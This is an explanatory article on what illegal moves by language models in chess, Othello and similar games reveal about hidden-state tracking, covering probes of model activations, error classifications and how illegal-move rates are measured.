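# What illegal moves in chess, Othello and other games reveal about how language models track hidden state

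## Games with exact rules as tests of hidden-state tracking

Researchers use chess, Othello and other games with exact rules to test whether language models keep track of facts that their input implies but does not state. A language model continues text, so when given the moves of a chess game, it will propose another move without seeing the board. Whether that move is legal depends on where the pieces stand after all the previous moves. An illegal move suggests an error somewhere between the list of moves and the answer, and a short program can detect it without human judgment.

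### Next-token prediction, layers and activations

Language models work on tokens: small units of text such as a word, a piece of a word or, in some chess models, the name of a square. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training it processes real sequences, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The aim, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes it, is to learn the probability of whole sequences by way of these single predictions:

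p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

The formula has no term for the board, so if the x's are chess moves, training rewards the model only for predicting the move the players made next.

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new vector for it. In a transformer, the standard design, a layer can use the vectors of all earlier tokens to do this. The numbers in these vectors are the network's activations. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a transformer with 12 layers, each of which computes 768 numbers per token. Thirty moves into a game, at two tokens a move, that comes to more than half a million activations. The weights stay fixed after training, so any trace of the current board that the network holds must be in the activations, which change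 with every input.

Whether such a trace exists is what the debate over "implicit world models" is about. An implicit world model is the set of rules and states that a sequence model's behaviour or internals imply, whether or not anyone built them in. People use the phrase loosely, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, tried to pin it down. For a board game their definition runs roughly as follows. Let W be the game as it happens on a real board, α the act of writing down the moves, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the written moves into activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear one, turns those activations into a picture of the position, and the picture agrees with the one that a person would get by looking at the board:

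φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

Here φ stands for looking at the board. The function g must be simple, because a complicated enough g could work out the position by itself, without relying on the network to have done so. For the same reason, they call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract the position directly from the input. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the table models the game.

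### Hidden state, and why games suit the question

A game's hidden state consists of the facts that determine what is possible next but that the model does not see and must infer. State tracking means keeping those facts correct as each new move arrives. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, write the state after t moves as a function of the moves alone, sₜ = State(m₁, …, mₜ). A fixed update rule applies each move to the old position to produce the new one. The rules of the game then determine the legal-move set, which is every move the player may make from that position. Once the position is known, the earlier moves hardly matter, apart from details such as draws by repetition.

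Hidden state is hard to check in ordinary prose. A novel may imply that a character has left the room, but readers can disagree, and no one has a full list of what is true at that point in the story. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers in games of chance, the clearest evidence about world models comes from domains where the hidden state is objectively defined and can be recovered from the text. Chess and Othello meet both conditions. Every standard game begins from the same position, each move changes the position in exactly one way, and the record of moves contains no noise. A program that implements the rules can therefore reconstruct the true position after any number of moves and compare it with the model's output.

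Random guessing does not explain legal play. Walker and Lyons encode a chess move as a source square, a target square and one of five promotion options, which makes 64 × 64 × 5 = 20,480 possible codes. Only 20 moves are legal in the starting position, so a model that picked codes at random would open with a legal move about once in a thousand tries.

A more serious rival explanation is that a model does well on human games by knowing what usually happens, since human players repeat the same openings and kinds of position. Researchers can easily test this with games of random legal moves, which, as Walker and Lyons point out, produce positions that obey the same rules but look nothing like human chess. A model should handle these positions if it has learned the update rule, but not if it relies on familiar patterns.

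### The rules of Othello

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, four discs start in the centre, two of each colour, and Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that it outflanks at least one opposing disc. Discs are outflanked when they form an unbroken straight row (across, down or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips every outflanked disc. Players must move if they can and otherwise forfeit the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, and the colour with more discs wins.

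A list of Othello moves records where players place discs, but not which discs change colour. In World Othello's sample game, Black opens on C4. This traps the white disc on D4 between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White answers on C3, which traps the D4 disc along the diagonal and turns it white again. The written record is only "C4 C3", although the disc on D4 has changed colour twice.

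In Othello, the colours of the discs are the difficult part to track. The list of moves shows which squares are full, since a disc never leaves the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a small Othello-playing transformer called Othello-GPT, makes this point formally: whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, but whether it is black, white or empty generally is not. Finding occupancy in a network's activations would therefore reveal little about the network. Whose turn it is can also be hidden, because Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square outside the centre, and none for a forfeited turn. A player can therefore move twice in a row without any mark in the text.

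### The chess rules that matter here

Chess has more rules, and most illegal moves worth discussing involve only a handful of them. The laws of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, include these:

- **Blocked lines.** Bishops move along diagonals, rooks along rows and columns, and queens along both. None of them may pass over another piece. No piece of any kind may land on a square that holds a piece of its own colour.
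- **Check and pins.** A king under attack is in check. No move may leave the player's own king under attack or expose it to one. A piece that alone shields its king from an enemy bishop, rook or queen is therefore pinned: it cannot leave the line of attack, however free its path looks.
- **Castling.** The king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook goes to the square that the king has just crossed. The right to do this disappears for good once the king has moved, and on one side once that side's rook has moved. It lapses temporarily while a piece stands in between, or while the enemy attacks the king's square, the square it crosses or the square where it lands.
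- **En passant.** When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, that enemy pawn may capture it as if it had advanced only one. The chance lasts for a single move.

Blocked lines and pins depend on where the pieces are now, while castling and en passant also depend on earlier moves. A king that steps forward and then back can no longer castle, even though the board looks the same as before. The hidden state in chess therefore has to include castling and en passant rights and the side to move, as well as the placement of the pieces.

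### One game in three notations

Chess players name the columns a to h and the rows 1 to 8, so White's king starts on e1 and Black's on e8. Here is a short game in the two usual formats for moves, followed by the resulting position in the usual format for positions. The game is a seven-move example from Toshniwal and colleagues plus one more move for each side.

```
PGN   1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6 4. Bb5 d6 5. O-O
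UCI   e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5 d7d6 e1g1
FEN   r1bqkbnr/ppp2pp1/2np3p/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQ1RK1 b kq - 1 5
```

PGN, short for Portable Game Notation, gives a letter for the piece (none for a pawn) and the square where it lands. It can omit the starting square, so when a record continues with "B", for bishop, the reader has to know which bishop can reach the target. UCI, the Universal Chess Interface format, gives the starting and landing squares but not the piece. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) notes that UCI also has no explicit mark for castling, check or checkmate. The last UCI move above, e1g1, is White castling, but it records only the king's move, not the rook's move from h1 to f1.

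A FEN record (Forsyth-Edwards Notation) describes one position. It has six fields, which the *PGN-Standard* specification defines. The long first field goes through the board from row 8 down to row 1, with capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. After it come the side to move (b), the castling rights that remain (kq, both of Black's), the en passant square (none), and two counters, one for the fifty-move draw rule and one for the move number. Laid out as a board, the first field looks like this:

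```
8  r . b q k b n r
7  p p p . . p p .
6  . . n p . . . p
5  . B . . p . . .
4  . . . P P . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  P P P . . P P P
1  R N B Q . R K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

It is Black's turn, and the knight on c6 cannot legally take the pawn on d4 (c6d4 in UCI) because White's bishop on b5 pins it to the king on e8. The pin has existed only since Black played d7d6, which took a pawn off that diagonal. Had Black played a7a6 instead, c6d4 would be legal. To work this out from the move list, a model has to combine the knight's arrival on c6, the bishop's arrival on b5, the pawn's departure from d7 and the fact that the king has never moved. With the FEN, the model does not have to reconstruct the board and can find the pin by checking one diagonal, but it must still apply the rules because the FEN does not list the legal moves.

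According to Toshniwal and colleagues, a model that sees only moves must infer whose turn it is, represent the locations of all the pieces, select one that can legally move, and make a legal move with it. An error in any of these steps can lead to an illegal move.

### Models trained on transcripts and general-purpose models

Research on these questions uses two kinds of network. One is the transcript-trained model, which learns from scratch on game moves alone, without a rulebook or diagrams, so whatever it has picked up about the board came from the moves. Examples are Othello-GPT and the chess model of Toshniwal and colleagues, which had a vocabulary of 77 tokens and learned from at most 200,000 games. The longest of the transformer training runs took less than a day on one consumer graphics card. These models are small enough that researchers can retrain the same network on different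 games, read its activations at any layer, or change the activations and see how this affects the next move.

General-purpose models are the large language models that people use for writing and programming. They are trained on broad text, which includes chess books, rules and many game records, before anyone asks them to play. Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of many of these models. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to test them through their answers, and adds that methods that depend on one model's internals are hard to apply to another. Reasoning models, which are general-purpose models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, add a further complication. They can list the pieces in their own text, so that part of the tracking happens there, outside the activations of any single step.

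With a general-purpose model, much also depends on the harness, the code around the model that builds its prompts, processes its answers and manages state (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). In a chess test, the harness shows the game, checks the move and returns the result or an error. If it gives the model an updated FEN every turn, the position is no longer hidden, so an illegal move is evidence of trouble applying the rules more than of trouble remembering the board. If it allows three attempts per turn, the number of illegal moves depends on whether failed attempts count. An illegal-move rate, the share of attempted moves that are illegal, means little unless we know whether the model was shown the current position and how failed attempts were counted.

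### Two opposed readings

Many people find it natural to conclude from a model's legal play that it represents the board internally. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents this argument through a story about a crow outside a window where people play Othello. The crow can hear everything but cannot see the board. After many games it starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal, so it seems the crow must be keeping track of the position.

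The opposite view holds that a network trained to predict sequences learns what Li and colleagues, in their Othello paper, call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of the process behind them. On this view, legal moves are good imitation, and illegal ones, such as moving a bishop sideways or through its own pawn, show that the network never had a representation of the board.

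The legality of a model's moves is not enough to establish whether it tracks the board. There are far too many Othello games for a model to store them all, but a large enough set of partial shortcuts might produce many legal moves without a representation of the board. Illegal moves are also weak evidence that a model lacks such a representation, since tournament chess players sometimes make them with the whole position in view. FIDE's penalty for a first illegal move is two extra minutes for the opponent, and a second normally loses the game.

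## What an illegal move can and cannot show

A model can produce an illegal move because it has tracked the board incorrectly, but also because it misapplied a rule to the correct position or chose a legal move and wrote it down wrongly. Splitting the task into steps and asking what a failure at each one would look like helps to tell these cases apart.

### From the move list to the written answer

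A model that receives only the moves has to read them, update the position after each one, retain that position accurately, work out which moves are legal, choose one, and write it in the notation the harness expects. These steps describe the task and may not match the network's computation. A transformer may merge several of them, and it may never compute a full list of legal moves.

| Step | Example of a fault | What an observer sees |
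|---|---|---|
| Read the moves | One move drops out of the record | Moves for the wrong side, or from an empty square |
| Update the state | The king castles but the rook stays in the corner | A move that was legal a moment ago |
| Keep the state | A pawn that moved long ago is back on its first square | A move that was legal much earlier |
| Derive the legal-move set | The model ignores pins | Errors that persist when the board is in view |
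| Choose | A tempting capture wins out over the legal moves | An illegal move even with the legal ones listed |
| Write the move | "Rh6" in place of "Nh6" | A near miss of a legal move, or unreadable text |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from classical computer engineering between failures, errors and faults. A failure is a visible breach of what the system should do, an error is a deviation in its state, and a fault is the candidate cause of the error. In chess, an illegal move is a failure, and a misplaced pawn in the model's representation of the board is an error. The error can go unnoticed for a long time because it can cause an illegal move only when the model tries a move that depends on that pawn.

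Some evidence suggests that these steps fail separately. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a written counter while carrying out simple operations, and extra blocks of text in the prompt damaged the counter far more than the operations. In the wrong answers that *ChessQA* (2025) sorted, GPT-5 sometimes misread the board and included pieces that weren't there, sometimes reasoned wrongly about legality, and sometimes analyzed the position soundly but gave the wrong final move.

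### Three illegal moves in one position

Suppose a game begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 d6 4.d4, and a model has to reply for Black.

```
8  r . b q k b n r
7  p p p . . p p p
6  . . n p . . . .
5  . B . . p . . .
4  . . . P P . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  P P P . . P P P
1  R N B Q K . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

The reply 4...Bb4+ is illegal because Black's own pawn on d6 blocks the bishop on f8. The move would be legal if that pawn were still on d7, so the error suggests that the model was using an outdated version of the board. The plus sign marks a check, and a bishop on b4 checks the king on e1 only if White's pawn has left d2. If the model based the sign on the position, it registered White's last move but missed Black's. It may instead have been imitating other openings in which White has played d4, where bishop checks on b4 are common.

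The capture 4...Nxd4 is harder to interpret. White's bishop pins the knight, as in the earlier example game. A model might play the capture because its board still has the pawn on d7, which would block the pin, or because it has every piece in the right place but does not check for pins.

An outdated board cannot explain 4...Rh6. The pawn on h7 has not moved, so the rook on h8 has never had a path to h6. The model may have failed to track the h7 pawn, or it may have failed to apply the rule that rooks cannot jump. It may also have written R instead of N, since 4...Nh6 is legal.

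A count would record only that three illegal moves occurred. Existing classifications give more detail, but they group these moves in other ways. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* uses seven error types. Under its definitions, Nxd4 and Rh6 both involve an "immovable piece", while Bb4+ falls into a mixed category that includes jumping over pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues' categories would put Bb4+ and Rh6 under blocked paths, and Nxd4 under moves that leave the king in check. Neither scheme records whether the move was legal earlier in the game, which is the most informative fact here and is easy to check with a program that implements the rules.

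According to *Verification*, only two of its seven categories of illegal move, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicate that the model has the board wrong. The common ones, immovable pieces and the mixed category, could come from a wrong board, poor knowledge of the rules or a wrong record of the game.

Even rough categories carry more information than a total. Toshniwal and colleagues gave their chess models 1,000 unfinished games, each with the starting square of the next move, and asked for the landing square. They then sorted the illegal answers:

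| Training games | Impossible for that piece | Path blocked | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With more training games, the total fell from 256 to 23. Moves such as a bishop going sideways almost disappeared, which suggests that the models learned to track which piece stood on the starting square. Errors involving blocked paths and exposed kings, which depend on several pieces at once, declined much more slowly. The table doesn't show whether a model lost track of the blocking piece or tracked it but failed to account for it.

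### Counting illegal moves

The same play can produce several illegal-move rates. Imagine a model that plays ten games of 40 moves each, or 400 turns. On eight turns its first attempt is illegal. On two of those its second attempt is illegal too, and then it finds a legal move. This gives:

- 10 illegal attempts out of 410, or 2.4%;
- 8 illegal first attempts in 400 turns, or 2.0%;
- no turns that end without a legal move, or 0%;
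- between 1 and 8 games out of 10 with an illegal attempt, depending on how the errors cluster.

All of these measures are reasonable, and published tests use different ones. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) divides illegal moves by turns, which would give 2.5% here, and separately reports games lost through ten illegal moves in a row. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), Kaggle's Game Arena, a public contest between models, allows three retries per position, and a model forfeits the game only if all four attempts fail. First attempts are the better measure of state tracking, because on a retry the model already knows that one particular move is illegal.

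Unreadable replies are a separate problem. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which models play through a small set of commands, found that 62.1% of mistakes were replies that the harness could not interpret and 37.9% were illegal moves. Counting both as illegal would overstate the illegal-move rate by a factor of more than two and a half.

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, also counted illegal moves separately from malformed replies. Joshi tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in a chess variant where each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. On every turn, the model saw the board and had to give a move, along with probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. In the first 25 moves, 1.2% of its attempted moves were illegal, but over 14% of its replies did not have the required form. Malformed replies also became more common as games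 went on, even in a control version with ordinary chess rules.

The rate of illegal moves also depends on the position. Black has 28 legal moves after 4.d4, whereas a player in check may have only two or three. When a piece other than the king had to move, the model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on their largest training set left its king in check on 7 of 26 prompts where the king was already in check, and on none of 835 where it was not. A test with many checks would therefore make the same model look much worse. Comparisons between games have the same weakness. *SPIN-Bench* found more illegal moves in chess than in simpler games, but in Connect Four, for example, every column is legal until it fills up.

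### How errors add up over a game

Small rates matter in long games. If every move has the same chance r of being illegal, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in n moves is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each move independently has a 1% chance of being illegal, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. That chance is about 4% at a rate of 0.1% per move and about 87% at a rate of 5%.

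Retries greatly change how often illegal moves end a game. If a fifth of attempts are illegal, nearly every 40-move game will contain at least one. But if the model is allowed four attempts per turn and they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16% per turn, and only about 6% of games end in a forfeit. In practice the attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that is tracking the wrong position may keep proposing moves that fit that position.

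The same objection applies across a whole game. A misplaced pawn can cause several illegal moves, so errors may cluster in a few games. Suppose the average rate is still 1%, but all the illegal moves fall in a tenth of the games, where the rate is 10%. Almost all of those games would contain an illegal move, so about 10% of all games would contain one instead of 33%.

Rates can also rise during a game. In Joshi's variant, illegal attempts rose from 1.2% in the model's first 25 moves to 4.5% in the next 25 and 20% after that, although the last figure is based on few turns. If the 1.2% rate held throughout, the formula would predict an illegal attempt in 38% of 40-move games. Using the 4.5% rate for moves 26 to 40 raises that to 63%. The model saw the board on every turn, so forgetting where the pieces were may not explain the rise.

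A model's earlier mistakes may cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model makes more errors when its own past errors are in its context, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Asking models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but that works only when the older turns are no longer needed, and a chess model that isn't shown the board needs every move. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the effect disappeared when models reasoned before they answered. Still, a harness that leaves rejected moves in the prompt could raise the illegal-move rate it is used to measure.

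*Tracking World States with Language Models* points out, for a related measure, that even without independence, the chance of a fully valid sequence shrinks exponentially with length if the chance of success at each step stays below some fixed number less than one. For chess, this means that long games will eventually contain an illegal move if the risk per move never drops below some minimum above zero. The 33% figure needs stronger assumptions, including independence.

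### Legal moves from a wrong board

The position after 4.d4 shows how easily a wrong board can produce legal moves. If a model applied the rules perfectly but had Black's pawn on d7 instead of d6, it would have 31 legal moves to choose from, 20 of which are also legal on the real board. Even a random choice among the 31 would pass a legality check about two times in three. Playing 4...Nf6 would not reveal the error, because the move is legal with the pawn on either square.

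Models trained on human games also do better on familiar kinds of move. When Toshniwal and colleagues gave their best-trained standard model the starting square of the piece that the human player had moved, it picked a legal landing square 97.7% of the time. When they gave it the square of another piece that could legally move, this fell to 91.9%. Tests on ordinary play therefore miss some of the models' failures. Similarly, the best chess models in *Verification* made legal moves over 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games, but an opponent program that searched for weaknesses could still force errors.

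Joshi describes a game that a model won while holding a false belief about where the hidden royal piece was. The model gave one square a 70% probability, another 20%, and a third zero. It then captured on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and the royal piece happened to be there. A record of moves and results would not reveal the model's error.

In a pilot test in the same study, DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning switched off played only legal moves but gave a properly formed statement of belief just 3.8% of the time. Joshi concludes that it was "demonstrably not tracking the board", which seems too strong. The harness showed the model the board, and a model can fail to give probabilities in the right format even when it has the position right. The test does show that a model can score perfectly on legality while giving almost no usable information about how it represents the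 state.

### Illegal moves from a correct board

Arguments about the limits of language models often make the opposite inference. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discusses a game in which an opponent's pawn moves sideways across several squares. He treats chess as evidence that language models cannot build and maintain models of the world. No pawn could ever make that move, so it does show that the system does not follow the rules reliably. But it does not show that the system had no representation of the position, because a system can have one and still make an error.

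Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, draw a similar conclusion from their own game, FLUX. Players take turns doubling or halving one number in a short row, and numbers that reach zero disappear. The researchers report that three language models made invalid moves about 10% of the time, and write that this "confirms that the model is not querying a maintained world state".

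The evidence cannot support this claim. The prompt contained the current row at every turn, so the models did not have to remember it, and badly formatted replies counted as invalid. The 10% may also be a share of games rather than moves, because the invalid column and the two columns for wins add up to 100% of games. Each player made about six moves per game, so if one invalid move was enough to put a game in that column, the rate per move was below 2%. The study calls its experiment a case study and warns against general conclusions, and that caution fits the evidence better than the word "confirms".

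*LLM CHESS* reports clearer cases of illegal moves that do not come from losing track of the position. Models sometimes asked for and received a list of the legal moves, then played a move that was not on it. With the list in the prompt, a model can play legally without knowing the board or the rules, so the error must come from using the list, choosing a move or writing it out.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* used a probe, a small classifier that reads the content of each square from a model's activations, and an opponent program that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. In models trained on roughly eight million games or more, only 2% to 19% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board, compared with 26% to 58% in models trained on half a million games. So in the models trained on more games, the activations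 usually held enough information to rule out the illegal move. Either the models failed to apply that information, or the process that picks the move does not use the board that the probe reads.

### Telling the cases apart

An illegal move becomes much more informative when researchers change one thing and look at the result. In the position after 4.d4, several kinds of evidence would help:

- **A different history.** If Black had played 3...a6 instead of 3...d6, both 4...Nxd4 and 4...Bb4+ would be legal. A model that gives these moves the same probability in both games is probably not using the position of the d-pawn.
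- **The position itself.** Adding a FEN to the prompt helps to separate trouble remembering the board from trouble applying the rules, unless the model misreads the FEN. *ChessQA* added an explicit list of the pieces to its prompts to deal with this possibility.
- **A fixed starting square.** Naming the piece that has to move, as Toshniwal and colleagues did, removes one part of the choice and shows whether the model can find a legal square for it.
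- **Matching mistakes.** A board with the pawn on d7 would allow 4...Bb4+, but it would also rule out 4...Bd7, the usual reply. A model that makes both mistakes probably has an outdated board. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, looked for this kind of consistency in GPT-4o. Its mistakes stayed the same across phrasings and languages, but very different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results.
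- **The activations.** Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that simple probes can separate legal from illegal moves in Othello-GPT. If a model's activations mark a move as illegal and the model plays it anyway, the fault probably lies in the choice. Researchers can also change the activations so that the probe reads a pawn on d7. If 4...Nxd4 then becomes more likely, the model's picture of the board is affecting its moves.

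## Reading the board from a model's activations

The activations of a small chess or Othello model are lists of several hundred unlabelled numbers. Nobody can see a position in them by looking, so researchers train probes to extract it. Reliable probes would help to distinguish the two main possible causes of an illegal move, a wrong internal board and a misapplied rule. But a probe's reliability is hard to judge, and an early conclusion about Othello-GPT depended on how the researchers had phrased the question.

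### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers run the model on thousands of games with its weights frozen and save the vector that one layer computes after each move. They replay the same games in a program that implements the rules to get the true content of all 64 squares after each move. They then train a separate classifier for each square to predict its content from the vector, and test the classifiers on games left out of training.

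The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

p = softmax(W x)

Here x is the activation vector, which has 512 numbers in Othello-GPT, and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. To score an answer, the probe multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in that answer's row and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Scores of 2 for "empty", 1 for "black" and 0 for "white" become 67%, 24% and 9%. A full set of probes for Othello has 64 × 3 = 192 rows, or 98,304 weights. Each row is also a direction in the space of activations. Adding a multiple of the row to x raises the score of its answer, so researchers can use the rows to edit the board as well as read it.

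A non-linear probe has an intermediate step:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe detect combinations of features that a linear probe misses, but also makes it harder to tell whether the network or the probe computed the position.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. In the Othello data of Li and colleagues, a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. The move number allows a better guess, because the board fills up as the game goes on. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) looked up the most common content of each square at each move number in 60,000 games. Guessing that content was right for 61.8% of squares, without any other information about the game.

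A network with the same design but random weights is a harder baseline to beat, because its activations still depend on the moves it receives and so carry some information about the game. Li and colleagues' linear probes got about 73% of squares right on an untrained Othello-GPT. A score of 75% on a trained network would therefore be almost no evidence that training had taught it to track the board.

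### Asking a chess model where its pieces are

Toshniwal and colleagues tested how well chess models track the board without training any classifiers. They gave the models an unfinished game and the starting square of the next move, then checked whether the predicted destination was legal. The games had run for 51 to 100 moves, counting White's and Black's separately, and none of these sequences appeared in the training data. The share of legal destinations rose from 74.0% with 15,000 training games to 97.7% with 200,000.

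Predicting where a piece will move requires the rules as well as the board, so they also tested piece location alone. During training, they inserted the letter of the moving piece before a random share of moves, 15% for the largest training set. In the test, the model was given an ordinary UCI record followed by a single letter, such as N for knight, and had to output a square. With 200,000 training games, it gave the square of a suitable piece 100% of the time when the letter matched the piece the player moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other pieces. With 15,000 games, the figures were 91.3% and 89.3%.

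This is good evidence that the models learned where the pieces are from the larger training set. But prompts can only test what the notation can express, and UCI has no way to ask whether d4 is empty. The answers also don't show how a model stores the position, or whether it uses the same information when it can move any piece.

### A board that linear probes missed

Li and colleagues used Othello-GPT to study whether a language model stores the board. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for validation. On games outside the training set, the synthetic model's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network.

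To check whether the model had memorized games, researchers trained a new one on 20 million random games that never began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the new model's error rate in testing was still only 0.02%.

These figures cover only the model's top choice at each step. Cao and colleagues instead had an Othello-GPT trained on random games generate 1,000 whole games by sampling from its probabilities, and 115 contained an illegal move. That is roughly 0.2% per move, about twenty times the rate for top choices.

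For the probes, Li and colleagues labelled every square as black, white or empty. The table gives the share of squares the probes got wrong, at whichever layer gave the best result.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Non-linear probes did far better than linear ones on the trained networks, but barely better on the untrained one. This control shows that a non-linear probe could not have produced the board from just any trace of the moves. The researchers concluded that the trained network represents the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

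The accuracy of moderately sized non-linear probes also varied with how recently a square had changed. It was lower just after a change, rose once the square had stayed the same for a while, and then fell again. Li and colleagues interpret this as a period of uncertainty followed, much later, by forgetting. If they are right, the network makes errors both when it updates the board and when it has to retain it over many moves. But the later drop might also occur because old information is harder to read with a probe of limited size, even if the network still has it.

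### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda and colleagues showed that the conclusion about non-linearity depended on the labels. They kept the synthetic Othello-GPT but relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). At the seventh of eight layers, relabelling raised the accuracy of linear probes from 74.8% to 99.6%. A non-linear probe with the old labels reached 98.7%.

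A little algebra explains the jump. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when

m × t = 1

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. If the activations contain m and t separately, it can recover either one, but it cannot multiply them to get the colour. A non-linear probe can approximate the product, which is why it succeeded with the old "black" and "white" labels. The new "mine" and "yours" labels suit a network that has to predict moves for both sides, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for Black and White.

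People naturally describe an Othello board in terms of black and white, and Nanda and colleagues present their result as a warning against projecting such preconceptions onto a network. Their result also means that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. If a probe cannot find a pinned knight in a chess model, the information may be missing, or the researchers' labels for the squares may not match how the model stores it.

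The untrained network used for comparison was a poor control. Probes on it got only about 35% of squares right, fewer than they would have by always answering "empty". Even so, a linear probe's success is more convincing than a flexible probe's, because a disc's current colour is generally not a linear function of the moves, so the network must have done at least some of the computation.

### Smaller networks and real chess games

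In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello models with one to eight layers on more than 20 million simulated games. The smallest model, with one layer and one attention head (the component that draws information from earlier tokens), still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Most of the larger models exceeded 99%.

Linear probes using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" correctly classified 90.8% of squares after the first layer of the eight-layer model and 99.5% near the end. Accuracy after the first layer was about the same in the one-layer and four-layer models, so a single-layer network appears to represent most of the board.

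That 90.8% is less impressive than it looks, because part of the board is easy with these labels. Empty squares follow from the list of moves, and so do discs that still have their original colour, provided the network tracks who made each move. Only the discs that have changed sides require more. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a learned world model suggests a stricter control, a linear probe that receives only the list of who moved where. The gain over that probe would measure what the network adds. The rise from 90.8% to 99.5% is better evidence of real tracking, since the remaining squares are presumably the difficult ones.

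The strongest results so far all came from random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) notes that the earlier Othello methods had worked poorly on a model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the training set was too small, and could test this with chess because billions of human games are available online. Karvonen trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict 16 million of these games one character at a time in PGN. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. None of 100 sampled games matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

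A chess square can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, so each probe had 13 possible outputs. Karvonen trained linear probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, using separate sets for White's and Black's turns.

| Network | Squares correct | Player skill correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
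| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Accuracy makes the untrained networks look better than they are, because so many squares in chess are empty. Karvonen also reports F1 scores for individual kinds of piece. An F1 score falls with both missed pieces and false positives, and reaches 1 only for a perfect probe. The scores were between 0.47 and 0.67 for the untrained 16-layer network and at least 0.98 for the trained one.

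Accuracy of 99.6% per square still allows for illegal moves. On a 64-square board, it means an average of about one wrong square in every four positions. Most of these errors wouldn't matter on a given turn, but one in a rook's path could lead to an illegal move. The figure doesn't show whether the errors come from the network or the probe.

The last column covers player skill, which has no bearing on whether a move is legal. The probe classified White as rated below 1,550 or above 2,050 on the Elo scale, where higher numbers mean stronger players. The networks were not given ratings during training, but estimating the players' strength can help a model predict human moves. Probes for the board were most accurate in the middle or later layers, while probes for skill were most accurate in the final layer. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the position and possible moves while it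 estimates skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it chooses.

### Changing the board inside the network

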